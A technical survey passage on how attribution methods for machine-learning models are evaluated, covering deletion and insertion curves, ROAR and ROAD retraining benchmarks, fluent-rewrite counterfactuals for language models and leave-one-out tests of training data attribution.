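# How attribution methods are evaluated: counterfactual tests, task benchmarks and human judgement

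## What attribution methods claim and how the claims are checked

Attribution methods are techniques for explaining a machine-learning model's output by dividing the credit for it among possible causes. A method assigns a number, called an attribution score, to each element that might have contributed, such as each word of the input or each document in the training data. Typically, a high score means the element raised the output, a negative score means it lowered the output, and a score near zero means it made little difference.

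The scores matter because people act on them. In the United States, a lender that rejects a loan application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes proposals to take those reasons from attribution methods when a model made the decision. A doctor may want to know whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. A developer who uses the scores to find the cause of a wrong prediction may repair the wrong thing if the scores are wrong.

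### Three kinds of attribution

Attribution research has three branches, which developed separately and assign scores to different things. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues for treating them as one subject.

Feature attribution gives a score to each part of a single input. Suppose a model labels the film review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" as positive. The features here are words, and most people would expect a high score for "superb" and a negative one for "thin". With images, the features are pixels, and the scores form a heat map over the picture.

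Training data attribution scores the examples a model learned from. For example, when a language model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", attribution tries to identify which training documents are responsible. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) studies facts of this sort. Pages that merely mention Warsaw and Poland together may have contributed as much as an encyclopedia entry on Warsaw. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) calls attribution for large language models a "fundamental open problem".

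Component attribution scores the internal parts of the model. The standard example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent model completes with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads (units that move information from one position in the text to another), and found 26 heads that are mainly responsible for it. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a few "Name Mover Heads" copy the remaining name to the output. Such a subset of components, with the connections between them, is called a circuit. Researchers still use this task. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) applies it to EuroLLM 1.7B,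 a newer model that picks the right name 99.9% of the time.

### Ways of computing the scores

Zhang and colleagues' main observation is that all three branches rely on the same few techniques. The table gives one or two methods for each combination of branch and technique.

| | Perturbation | Gradients | Linear approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | occlusion, SHAP | Integrated Gradients | LIME |
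| Training data attribution | leave-one-out retraining | influence functions | datamodels |
| Component attribution | activation patching | attribution patching | COAR |

Perturbation means changing an element of the input and observing the output. Occlusion, one of the oldest methods, covers part of an image with a grey square and records how far the prediction moves. The grey is a replacement value for the removed pixels, which is needed because most models cannot accept an input with missing parts. Changing one element at a time misses joint effects. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", deleting only one of them may leave the prediction unchanged, and both words would then score near zero.

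SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, deals with joint effects by borrowing the Shapley value from game theory. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given only the features in $S$. The difference on the right is what feature $i$ adds once the features in $S$ are already known. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly those features come before $i$. So the score is the average contribution of the feature over every order in which one could reveal the input. The number of subsets doubles with each extra feature, and in practice people estimate the sum from a sample.

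Gradient methods ask how steeply the output changes when an element changes by a tiny amount. They are cheap, since one backward pass through the network yields the gradient for every element at once, but a raw gradient can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although $x$ is the only thing that could have brought the output up from 0. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input $x$:

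$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores then sum to the difference between the model's outputs at $x$ and at the baseline, and in the example $x$ gets the full score of 1.

For training data the natural perturbation is leave-one-out (LOO): remove one example, retrain the model and measure the change. Nobody can afford this for every document in a large corpus. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took a shortcut from robust statistics, which estimates what would happen if a training example $z$ counted slightly more:

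$$\mathcal{I}(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which measures the model's error on an example. The gradients are with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A negative value means extra weight on $z$ would reduce the error on the test case. Multiplying by $-1/n$, for $n$ training examples, estimates the effect of removing $z$. The derivation assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate this assumption.

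Attribution patching is a similar shortcut for components. It approximates activation patching, in which the researcher runs the model on two sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether John or Mary hands over the bag. The researcher then copies a single internal activation from one run into the other and measures how much the answer shifts. Each copy requires another run of the model. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, instead multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the answer. This gives an estimate for every activation from two forward passes and one backward pass. For GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimates that this reduces the computation about 30,000-fold. He recommends using the technique to generate hypotheses and slower methods to confirm them. His caution seems justified, because *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang,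 2026) treats activation patching as the reference and shows that the estimate can be badly wrong when later layers respond to the change in a strongly non-linear way.

The last column of the table covers methods that fit a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour. LIME deletes many subsets of the words in a review, records the prediction each time, fits a linear model to the results and uses its coefficients as the scores. Datamodels do the same with subsets of the training data, and COAR with subsets of components. The columns overlap, since the data for the fit come from perturbing the input, and Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns Shapley values under one particular weighting.

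### Why there is no answer key

Attribution scores cannot be checked against known correct answers. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that if people understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation is right, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, annotators cannot supply the correct scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the proxies used instead, each of which has its own assumptions.

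Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an experiment to test their attribution method, Integrated Gradients. On a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, the method credited pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. One common test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, so it would count the leaf pixels as a mistake. But the network may well have used the leaf, in which case the attributions are right and the box is irrelevant. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a faulty attribution method from a model that behaves oddly, or from a side effect of altering the image. They therefore based their design on axioms instead of experiments. These axioms are properties that any sensible method ought to have, such as giving identical attributions to two networks whose outputs are identical on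 every input.

Axioms rule out some attribution methods but don't single out one as correct. For example, the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each variable half, because the output rises only when the second variable changes, and each variable comes second in one of the two possible orders. Although the function is fully known, Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

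Attribution scores for real models cannot be checked against a full set of known correct answers, for two reasons. People do not understand real models well enough to produce those answers, and even when they do understand a model, "how much did this contribute?" can have several defensible answers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because each is correct relative to its own reference point and assumptions. This applies to the exact division of credit, but some answers are still wrong. If a function ignores a variable entirely, a large score for that variable is an error under any of the usual axioms. Some researchers therefore build cases in which part of the answer is certain in advance. For example, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses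 invented facts that a model can only have learned from known documents.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, from plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people. Without a known correct explanation for comparison, people may be tempted to accept an explanation because it is plausible.

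Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented system that highlights words in a text to illustrate how an explanation can help users without being faithful to the model. When the model's answer is right, the system highlights random content words. When the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, so they make better decisions. But the highlights are all unfaithful, because the model gave the highlighted text no special weight. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, because nothing in it would give the judge reason to doubt it.

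Something similar happens in trained models. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained image classifiers on pictures of clothing pasted onto photographs, and added a giveaway to the training images. In one version, this was a coloured square in the corner whose colour matched the label up to 95% of the time. They then added a training penalty intended to move the model's heat map onto the garment. Averaged over their settings, such penalties raised the measured overlap between map and garment by as much as 14 percentage points. On test images where the giveaway no longer predicted the label, accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points. A larger gain was possible, since training the model on images with everything but the garment masked out added up to 4.8 points. Someone looking at the improved heat maps would have concluded that the model had largely stopped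 relying on the giveaway, but the accuracy figures give little support for that.

Researchers also confuse plausibility with faithfulness. Lundberg and Lee supported SHAP partly with user studies in which its scores agreed better with human intuition than those of rival methods, and Jacovi and Goldberg list their paper among those that blur the two properties. Agreement with intuition is evidence of plausibility, but it bears on faithfulness only if the model works the way people expect, which is usually in doubt. A cruder check, based on a 2018 result, catches some of the worst cases. If an explanation stays the same after someone randomises the model's weights, it cannot be about the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats passing this check as a minimum standard.

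Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. An explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, so there is always an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask whether the explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task and purpose.

### Three families of test

Zhang and colleagues sort the available checks into counterfactual tests, task-specific benchmarks and human evaluation, and briefly assess each. Their paper is a position paper, so it is safer to treat these assessments as hypotheses than as findings.

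A counterfactual test removes or changes elements and compares the effect with what the scores predicted. The experimenter can delete the high-scoring elements and see whether the output changes sharply, or keep only those elements and see whether the output stays much the same. Zhang and colleagues consider this the more rigorous kind of validation but say it often takes too much computation to carry out. Deleting a word from a review takes only one more run of the model, while deleting a document from the training data means training the model again. Sundararajan and colleagues had already questioned the test's rigour in 2017, objecting that a prediction may change merely because the altered image resembles nothing the network saw in training. Shanklin and colleagues prove that common versions of the test can also rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In addition, the test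 and the method can be the same operation. Leave-one-out retraining is used both to compute scores and to judge them, so a method built on removal has an advantage in a test built on removal.

Task-specific benchmarks measure how well the scores work for a particular job, such as finding mislabelled training examples, finding a change to the input that flips the output, or choosing which components to prune from a network. Zhang and colleagues consider these benchmarks easier to run but say the results often fail to carry over to other tasks. Their survey suggests that this is because influence functions tend to give high scores to outliers and mislabelled examples, which helps when looking for bad labels but is much less useful when looking for the documents behind a particular answer.

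In human evaluation, experts or users assess the explanations. Zhang and colleagues call it a gold standard "in many cases", but warn that it scales badly, is expensive and is open to bias. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation measures plausibility and should play no part in testing faithfulness. They also argue that better performance by users is no substitute for such a test, as the punctuation example shows. The two positions are compatible only if human evaluation is the gold standard for something other than faithfulness, such as whether people can understand and use an explanation.

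## Removing input features and watching the prediction

Counterfactual tests of feature attribution require little enough compute to run on thousands of inputs, which largely explains their popularity. The main difficulty is defining what it means to remove a feature. A network will produce some output for a half-blank photograph or a sentence with missing words, but that output can be erratic, and most of the later work on these tests tries to address this problem.

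### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test has four steps.

1. Rank the features from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Swap the top feature for a replacement value, such as grey for a pixel, and record the model's output for the class it originally predicted.
3. Swap the next feature as well, record the output again, and continue until no original feature remains.
4. Plot the output against the number of features removed and compute the area under the curve.

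With a good ranking the output falls early, so a small area is better. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, write the score as a sum over the steps:

$$\mathrm{Deletion}(x,u)=\sum_{i=1}^{d} f\bigl(\Pi(x,u_{1:i})\bigr)$$

Here $u$ is the ranking of the $d$ features, $u_{1:i}$ is its first $i$ entries, and $\Pi$ puts replacement values in those positions. The insertion test instead starts from an input of only replacement values and restores the original features from the highest score down, so the output should rise early and a larger area is better. Some researchers also delete the lowest-scoring features first; a good ranking then leaves the output almost unchanged until many features have been deleted.

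Suppose a model gives the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and two attribution methods rank four of the review's words differently.

| Words removed | Ranking A: superb, acting, plot, thin | Ranking B: acting, plot, superb, thin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
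| Average of steps 1 to 4 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Ranking A scores better because it removes "superb" first. The curves meet after three steps, when both rankings have removed the same three words. Both rise at the end, when "thin" is removed, because that word counted against a positive prediction. The score of 0.39 is useful only when compared with another ranking's score for the same model and input.

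### Four related measures

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced for text in 2020, replace the curve with a single cut. Let $r$ be the set of top-scoring words and $x\setminus r$ the input without them. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(r).$$

If $r$ contains only "superb", comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. If the model gives "superb" on its own a probability of 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a low score means that the words do suffice. For the review with both "superb" and "brilliant", an explanation that names only one of them would do well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness.

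These measures use the scores only to rank or select features. Infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues in 2019, also tests their size. Sarpong and Commey give it as

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi,f,x)=\mathbb{E}_{I\sim\mu}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where $\phi$ is the vector of attribution scores and $I$ is a random change to the input, drawn from a distribution $\mu$ that the experimenter chooses. The term $I^{\top}\phi$ is the change in output that the scores predict, and the inner bracket is the change that occurs. Suppose we code each word as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the scores are 0.40 for "superb" and 0.10 for "acting". Removing both should then lower the output by 0.50. It actually falls by 0.55, so the squared error is 0.0025, and infidelity is the average of such errors over many random changes.

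For a fixed $\mu$, there is a formula for the scores with the lowest possible infidelity:

$$\phi^*=\mathbb{E}\bigl[II^{\top}\bigr]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[I\,(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr]$$

This is a least-squares regression of the change in output on the change in input, so the choice of $\mu$ determines the ideal explanation. Sarpong and Commey note that small Gaussian changes test robustness to noise, while changes to a few features at a time test the effect of removing them.

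Faithfulness correlation, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura proposed in 2020, is more lenient about size. The experimenter draws many random sets $S$ of $k$ features, swaps each set for replacement values $\bar{x}$, and computes

$$\operatorname{corr}_{S:\,|S|=k}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\;\; f(x)-f(x_{S\leftarrow\bar{x}})\Bigr).$$

A correlation near 1 means that removing sets of features with larger total scores produces larger drops in the prediction. Doubling every score changes the infidelity but not the correlation, so a method that gets the proportions right but the scale wrong will pass the correlation test and may fail the infidelity test.

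### Why a drop may not mean importance

All of these measures run the model on inputs it never saw in training. Unlike a person, a network has not learned that grey patches in a photograph mean something is missing. When Picard and colleagues gave an image classifier pictures made up entirely of common replacement values, it confidently predicted a class for most of them.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters. Their ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, had 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour cut its accuracy to 0.5%. A new network trained on images with 90% of the pixels missing reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was still in the images. By this estimate,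 lost information explains only about 13 of the 76 points by which accuracy fell, and the rest of the fall came from showing the original network images unlike those it was trained on.

This effect may not cancel out even when every method removes the same number of pixels, because scattered grey dots and a single grey block are unfamiliar to the network in different ways. In Hooker and colleagues' experiment without retraining the network, three popular attribution methods all seemed to work, because removing the pixels they ranked highest made accuracy fall steeply. But removing random pixels also made accuracy fall steeply.

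### The replacement value can decide the winner

A better filler might look less strange than grey patches. Picard and colleagues tried 11 fillers, including zeros, the average colour, random noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled image frequencies. They used deletion to score more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The rankings depended so heavily on the filler that they consider deletion unreliable for comparing methods.

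The same conflict arises in the linear model $f(x)=3x_1+x_2$ at the input $(1,5)$. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 5, so the best deletion order starts with $x_2$. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value gives scores of 3 and 5, which rank the features correctly. If "removing" a feature instead means subtracting random noise between 0 and 1, the output falls on average by 1.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, so the best order starts with $x_1$. Now the plain gradients, 3 and 1, give the right order instead of the products.

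Picard and colleagues prove the general version for linear models. With zeros as the filler, the optimal methods are gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE, which averages the model's output over many random masks. With noise, they are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. (Their proof adds the noise, but subtracting it, as their own definition requires, would favour exactly the reverse of the gradient order. The result would still conflict with the one for zeros, because the effect of noise depends only on the weights.) How a linear model works is fully known, so the conflict arises because the two fillers measure different things. Zeros measure the effect of a feature's absence, and noise measures the effect of small changes to it.

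Across 14,000 explanations, insertion's rankings for the ResNet50 barely changed with the filler, but this stability may come from a bias common to all the fillers. Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each altered image was to the network, using the distance between its representation inside the network and that of the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from images that still resembled the training data. Insertion starts from the least familiar image, so it favours whichever method makes the picture recognisable in the fewest steps. Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, but the combined rankings still varied with the filler.

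Existing fillers also involve a trade-off, because those that remove more information tend to produce stranger images. A generative model could avoid this by filling the gap with something natural. Picard and colleagues object with the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful heat map highlights the snow, but when the snow is removed, the generative model fills the gap with more snow because the rest of the image shows a dog outdoors in winter. The prediction therefore doesn't change, and the faithful map gets a poor score.

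Their own solution is to compute a filler for each network by searching for an image that brings the activations just before the final layer as close as possible to zero. This filler removes more information than the standard fillers while staying closer to the training data. However, both measurements depend on activations that the search was designed to shrink, so some of the improvement follows from how the filler was computed. The better trade-off also does not yet show that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is more accurate.

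### Retraining the model: ROAR

Hooker and colleagues instead made the altered images familiar to the network by including them in training. In their benchmark, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), they compute attribution scores for every training and test image and replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in each with the average colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. They repeat this with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels. If the highest-scoring pixels are the informative ones, accuracy should fall sharply, or at least further than when randomly chosen pixels are replaced.

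Removing the features ranked highest by plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation (a modified gradient that blocks negative signals) lowered accuracy less than removing random features, at every level of removal and on all three data sets. These methods also did no better than a simple edge detector that doesn't use the network. SmoothGrad, which averages 15 noisy estimates, was no improvement. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better than random choice. SmoothGrad-Squared differs from SmoothGrad only in squaring each estimate before averaging, and Hooker and colleagues could not explain why this helped so much. Others have since found similar results for some of these methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, did not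 drop until 70% of the pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients were removed.

ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues evaluated 18 variants of attribution methods at five levels on three data sets, once removing the top pixels and once keeping only those. This produced 540 altered data sets, and they trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in total. Few groups have the computing resources for this. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs to compare eight methods, and used CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet, which would have required too much computation.

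A more basic objection is that ROAR evaluates an explanation of one network by the accuracy of another. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. That seems reasonable, but stable accuracy is much weaker evidence that the pixels were uninformative to the original network. With the husky classifier, if a faithful map points to the snow and we delete the snow from every image, the new network can learn to recognise the dog. Accuracy hardly changes, so the map looks uninformative although it was right about the original network. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the data set.

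Hooker and colleagues' demonstration on artificial data illustrates the problem, although they present it as evidence for retraining. They generated 16 features, four of which carry a signal, and mixed noise from a common source into all 16. Then they deleted the twelve features without signal first, calling this the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until they began deleting the signal features. However, a least-squares model fitted to such data will generally use the other twelve features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it, so deleting them makes that model less accurate. A retrained model can cancel the noise using only the four remaining features. ROAR correctly identifies which features carry the signal here, but not all the features the original model relied on.

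### Information in the shape of the hole: ROAD

Retraining can also cause a good attribution method to score badly. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted early on that a network trained on images with grey patches can learn from the position of the patches. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution method highlights the object, ROAR blanks it out, and the retrained network infers the answer from the location of the blank. Accuracy stays high, so the method gets a bad score.

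Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, tested how much information leaks this way. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which are black-and-white maps of the removed pixels. The network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one that saw the full images. This may help explain why some methods did worse than random in ROAR, since an attribution mask, unlike a random one, often contains clues about the class.

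Their analysis splits what ROAR measures into parts. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask, $x'$ the altered image, and $I(\cdot\,;\cdot)$ the mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity tells us about another. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask. The last term cancels the mask's contribution if the altered image doesn't reveal where the mask was. With a uniform grey filler it cancels nothing, because the grey pixels show where the mask was.

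Rong and colleagues' remedy is noisy linear imputation, which fills in missing pixels in a way that is hard to spot. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are missing too, the averages form a system of linear equations, which a computer solves quickly. The method then adds a little random noise to prevent a network from recognising the pattern.

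To test the new filler, Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once deleting the most important pixels first and once the least important. With a fixed filler and retraining, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients came last of the four Integrated Gradients variants in one order and first in the other. With the new filler, the correlation rose to 0.61. The new filler also raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining, from 0.15 to 0.84 for one deletion order and from 0.09 to 0.94 for the other. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining step and named the result RemOve And Debias (ROAD). Evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR on the same hardware. Dropping retraining also answers the objection about the wrong model, because ROAD tests the network that the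 scores are supposed to explain.

### Blurred maps and changing leaderboards

Agreement between two versions of a test is encouraging, but both could share a bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, revised for a 2026 workshop, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found a bias that affects both ROAR and ROAD. They blurred finished attribution maps without using the network or the image again. By a theorem of information theory, this cannot add information about the network, yet a Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

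The likely reason is that a blurred map removes solid patches. When Song and colleagues deleted a random half of the pixels from photographs of birds, a retrained network still reached 71% accuracy. When they deleted a random rectangle of the same area, it reached 28%. A network can recover the content of scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, but a block may hide the whole bird. This may also explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did best in the original ROAR tests. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely over the image. Across unblurred maps, Song and colleagues found that the smoothness of the map alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the data set and the share of pixels removed.

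They also give a small example in which a worthless explanation gets a perfect score. There are two features, both coin flips, and the label equals the first. An attribution method points to whichever feature the model relies on. Suppose we then change its output so that it always points to the first feature. The explanation is now the same for every model, so it gives no information about any of them. But deleting the first feature removes all information about the label, so ROAR accuracy drops to chance.

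Blurring doesn't necessarily make maps worse, because a noisy map may contain more information in total and still rank the pixels badly. Sarpong and Commey report that Yeh and colleagues found smoothing often improves infidelity scores too. Song and colleagues advise reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside their ROAR scores, which is safer than concluding that blurring does harm. Their experiments cover only images, and the effect was inconclusive for Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse to begin with.

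Rankings also depend on the network and data set used in the test. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared eight attribution methods using six image networks, four data sets and both deletion orders. Rankings agreed strongly (a rank correlation above 0.8) in 2 of 18 comparisons between networks and 5 of 18 between data sets. A smaller check using ROAD on four of these settings found no strong agreement. Rankings were stable only across different training stages of the same network.

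To deal with this inconsistency, Duan and colleagues average all the rankings into one leaderboard. Gradient times input comes first and Integrated Gradients second. The high rank of Integrated Gradients is surprising because it lost to random choice in ROAR, but the leaderboard has no random control and involves no retraining. Averaging may also hide real differences between networks, since a method could be faithful for one and poor for another. Someone who needs to explain a particular network would do better to run the test on that network than to trust the leaderboard.

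### Fluent rewriting for language models

Choosing a filler is harder for text than for images, because text has no equivalent of averaging the neighbouring pixels. Some older language models were trained to fill in blanks, but most current ones were trained to predict the next word and did not encounter such blanks in training. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) therefore replaces the important words with other words that read naturally.

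The test uses two language models. The predictor, whose explanations are being tested, classifies texts, for instance as positive or negative reviews. The editor is a model trained to fill gaps in a text so that the result fits a given label. The attribution method scores each word in the text, and the 10% of words with the highest scores are blanked out. The editor then fills the gaps to fit the predictor's second choice of label. If the predictor's answer doesn't change, the share of blanked words goes up by ten percentage points, to a maximum of 50%. A method that picks out the words the predictor relies on should allow the editor to flip the answer with few changes, so a lower percentage is better.

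Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tried this on two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model. They had fine-tuned one on the classification task, and the other was an off-the-shelf model for following general instructions. They first checked how often the altered texts were out-of-distribution, meaning less probable according to the predictor than 99% of the original sentences. For the off-the-shelf model, replacing words with the placeholder for unknown words made at least 97% of the texts out-of-distribution. Deleting the words did so for 20% to 81% of the texts, depending on the attribution method that had chosen the words, and using the editors did so for 1% to 11%. For the fine-tuned model, fewer than 3% of the texts were out-of-distribution with any of the replacements.

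The figure for the fine-tuned model may be low because fine-tuning made the model robust to gaps, or because it weakened the model's general ability to recognise normal text, so that its probabilities no longer reflect the damage. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite earlier work showing that fine-tuning has the second effect. In either case, the choice of replacement mattered little for the fine-tuned model, since all the replacements produced similar rankings of the attribution methods. For the off-the-shelf model, only the three editors agreed well with one another, while the cruder replacements produced conflicting rankings.

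The next table shows the average percentage of words that had to be blanked out with the smallest editor. SST-2 and IMDB are collections of film reviews, and AG-News contains news items in four categories. Each figure comes from 200 texts. Erasure is occlusion applied to words, and KernelSHAP is the regression version of SHAP.

| Attribution method | Fine-tuned: SST-2 | IMDB | AG-News | Off the shelf: SST-2 | IMDB | AG-News |
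|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| Erasure | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| Gradient × input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
| Random words | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

For the fine-tuned model, the simple methods clearly beat random choice on film reviews, but the two methods with the most elaborate theory did not. For the off-the-shelf model, the advantages shrank to a few points, and on news items no method beat random choice consistently across the editors. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that attribution works less well for general-purpose models.

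The results for the methods that did worse call for some caution. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh approximated the integral in Integrated Gradients with only five steps, where Hooker and colleagues used 25, so they tested a cruder version of the method. The scale also compresses differences, because a text whose label never flips counts as 50% however close it came. The result also depends partly on the editor. A skilled editor may flip a review's label by fitting a "not" into almost any gap, or by exploiting some quirk of the predictor, which Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh list among the limitations. In either case, the label flips whether or not the original words in those positions mattered.

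## Retraining on altered data to test training data attribution

Counterfactual tests of training data attribution avoid the main problem with deletion tests on inputs, which is choosing a value to replace what was deleted. A corpus with some documents missing is still an ordinary corpus, and a model trained on it is an ordinary model. However, each removal requires a new training run, and two runs on identical data produce different models because training starts from random parameters and goes through the examples in random order. A number called the random seed determines both the starting parameters and the order.

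### Removing one example or a group

Suppose a small model completes "The capital of Poland is" with either "Warsaw" or "Kraków", and only four of its training documents affect which. A is an encyclopedia entry on Warsaw, B is a near-copy of A from another website, C is a travel guide that calls Warsaw the capital, and D is an old text that calls Kraków the capital. The output is the log-odds of "Warsaw" over "Kraków", which are positive when "Warsaw" is the more probable answer. With all four documents in the training data, the output is 1.7.

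In a leave-one-out (LOO) test, for example, a model's output might be 1.7 when it is trained on all the documents, 1.6 without document A, 1.7 without B, 1.1 without C and 2.1 without D. Subtracting each of the last four outputs from 1.7 gives LOO effects of 0.1, 0, 0.6 and −0.4. The tester then correlates these effects with the scores that an attribution method gave the same documents.

Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran this test on GPT-2 small in *LoRIF*. LoRIF is an influence-function method that builds on a similar one, LoGRA, and compresses the gradient it stores for each training example. They picked 50 of the 1,024 training passages at random. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models that each left out one of the 50 picked, for a total of 2,550 runs. Within a seed, all the models started from the same parameters and trained on the same batches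 in the same order, except that leaving out a passage reduced one batch from eight passages to seven.

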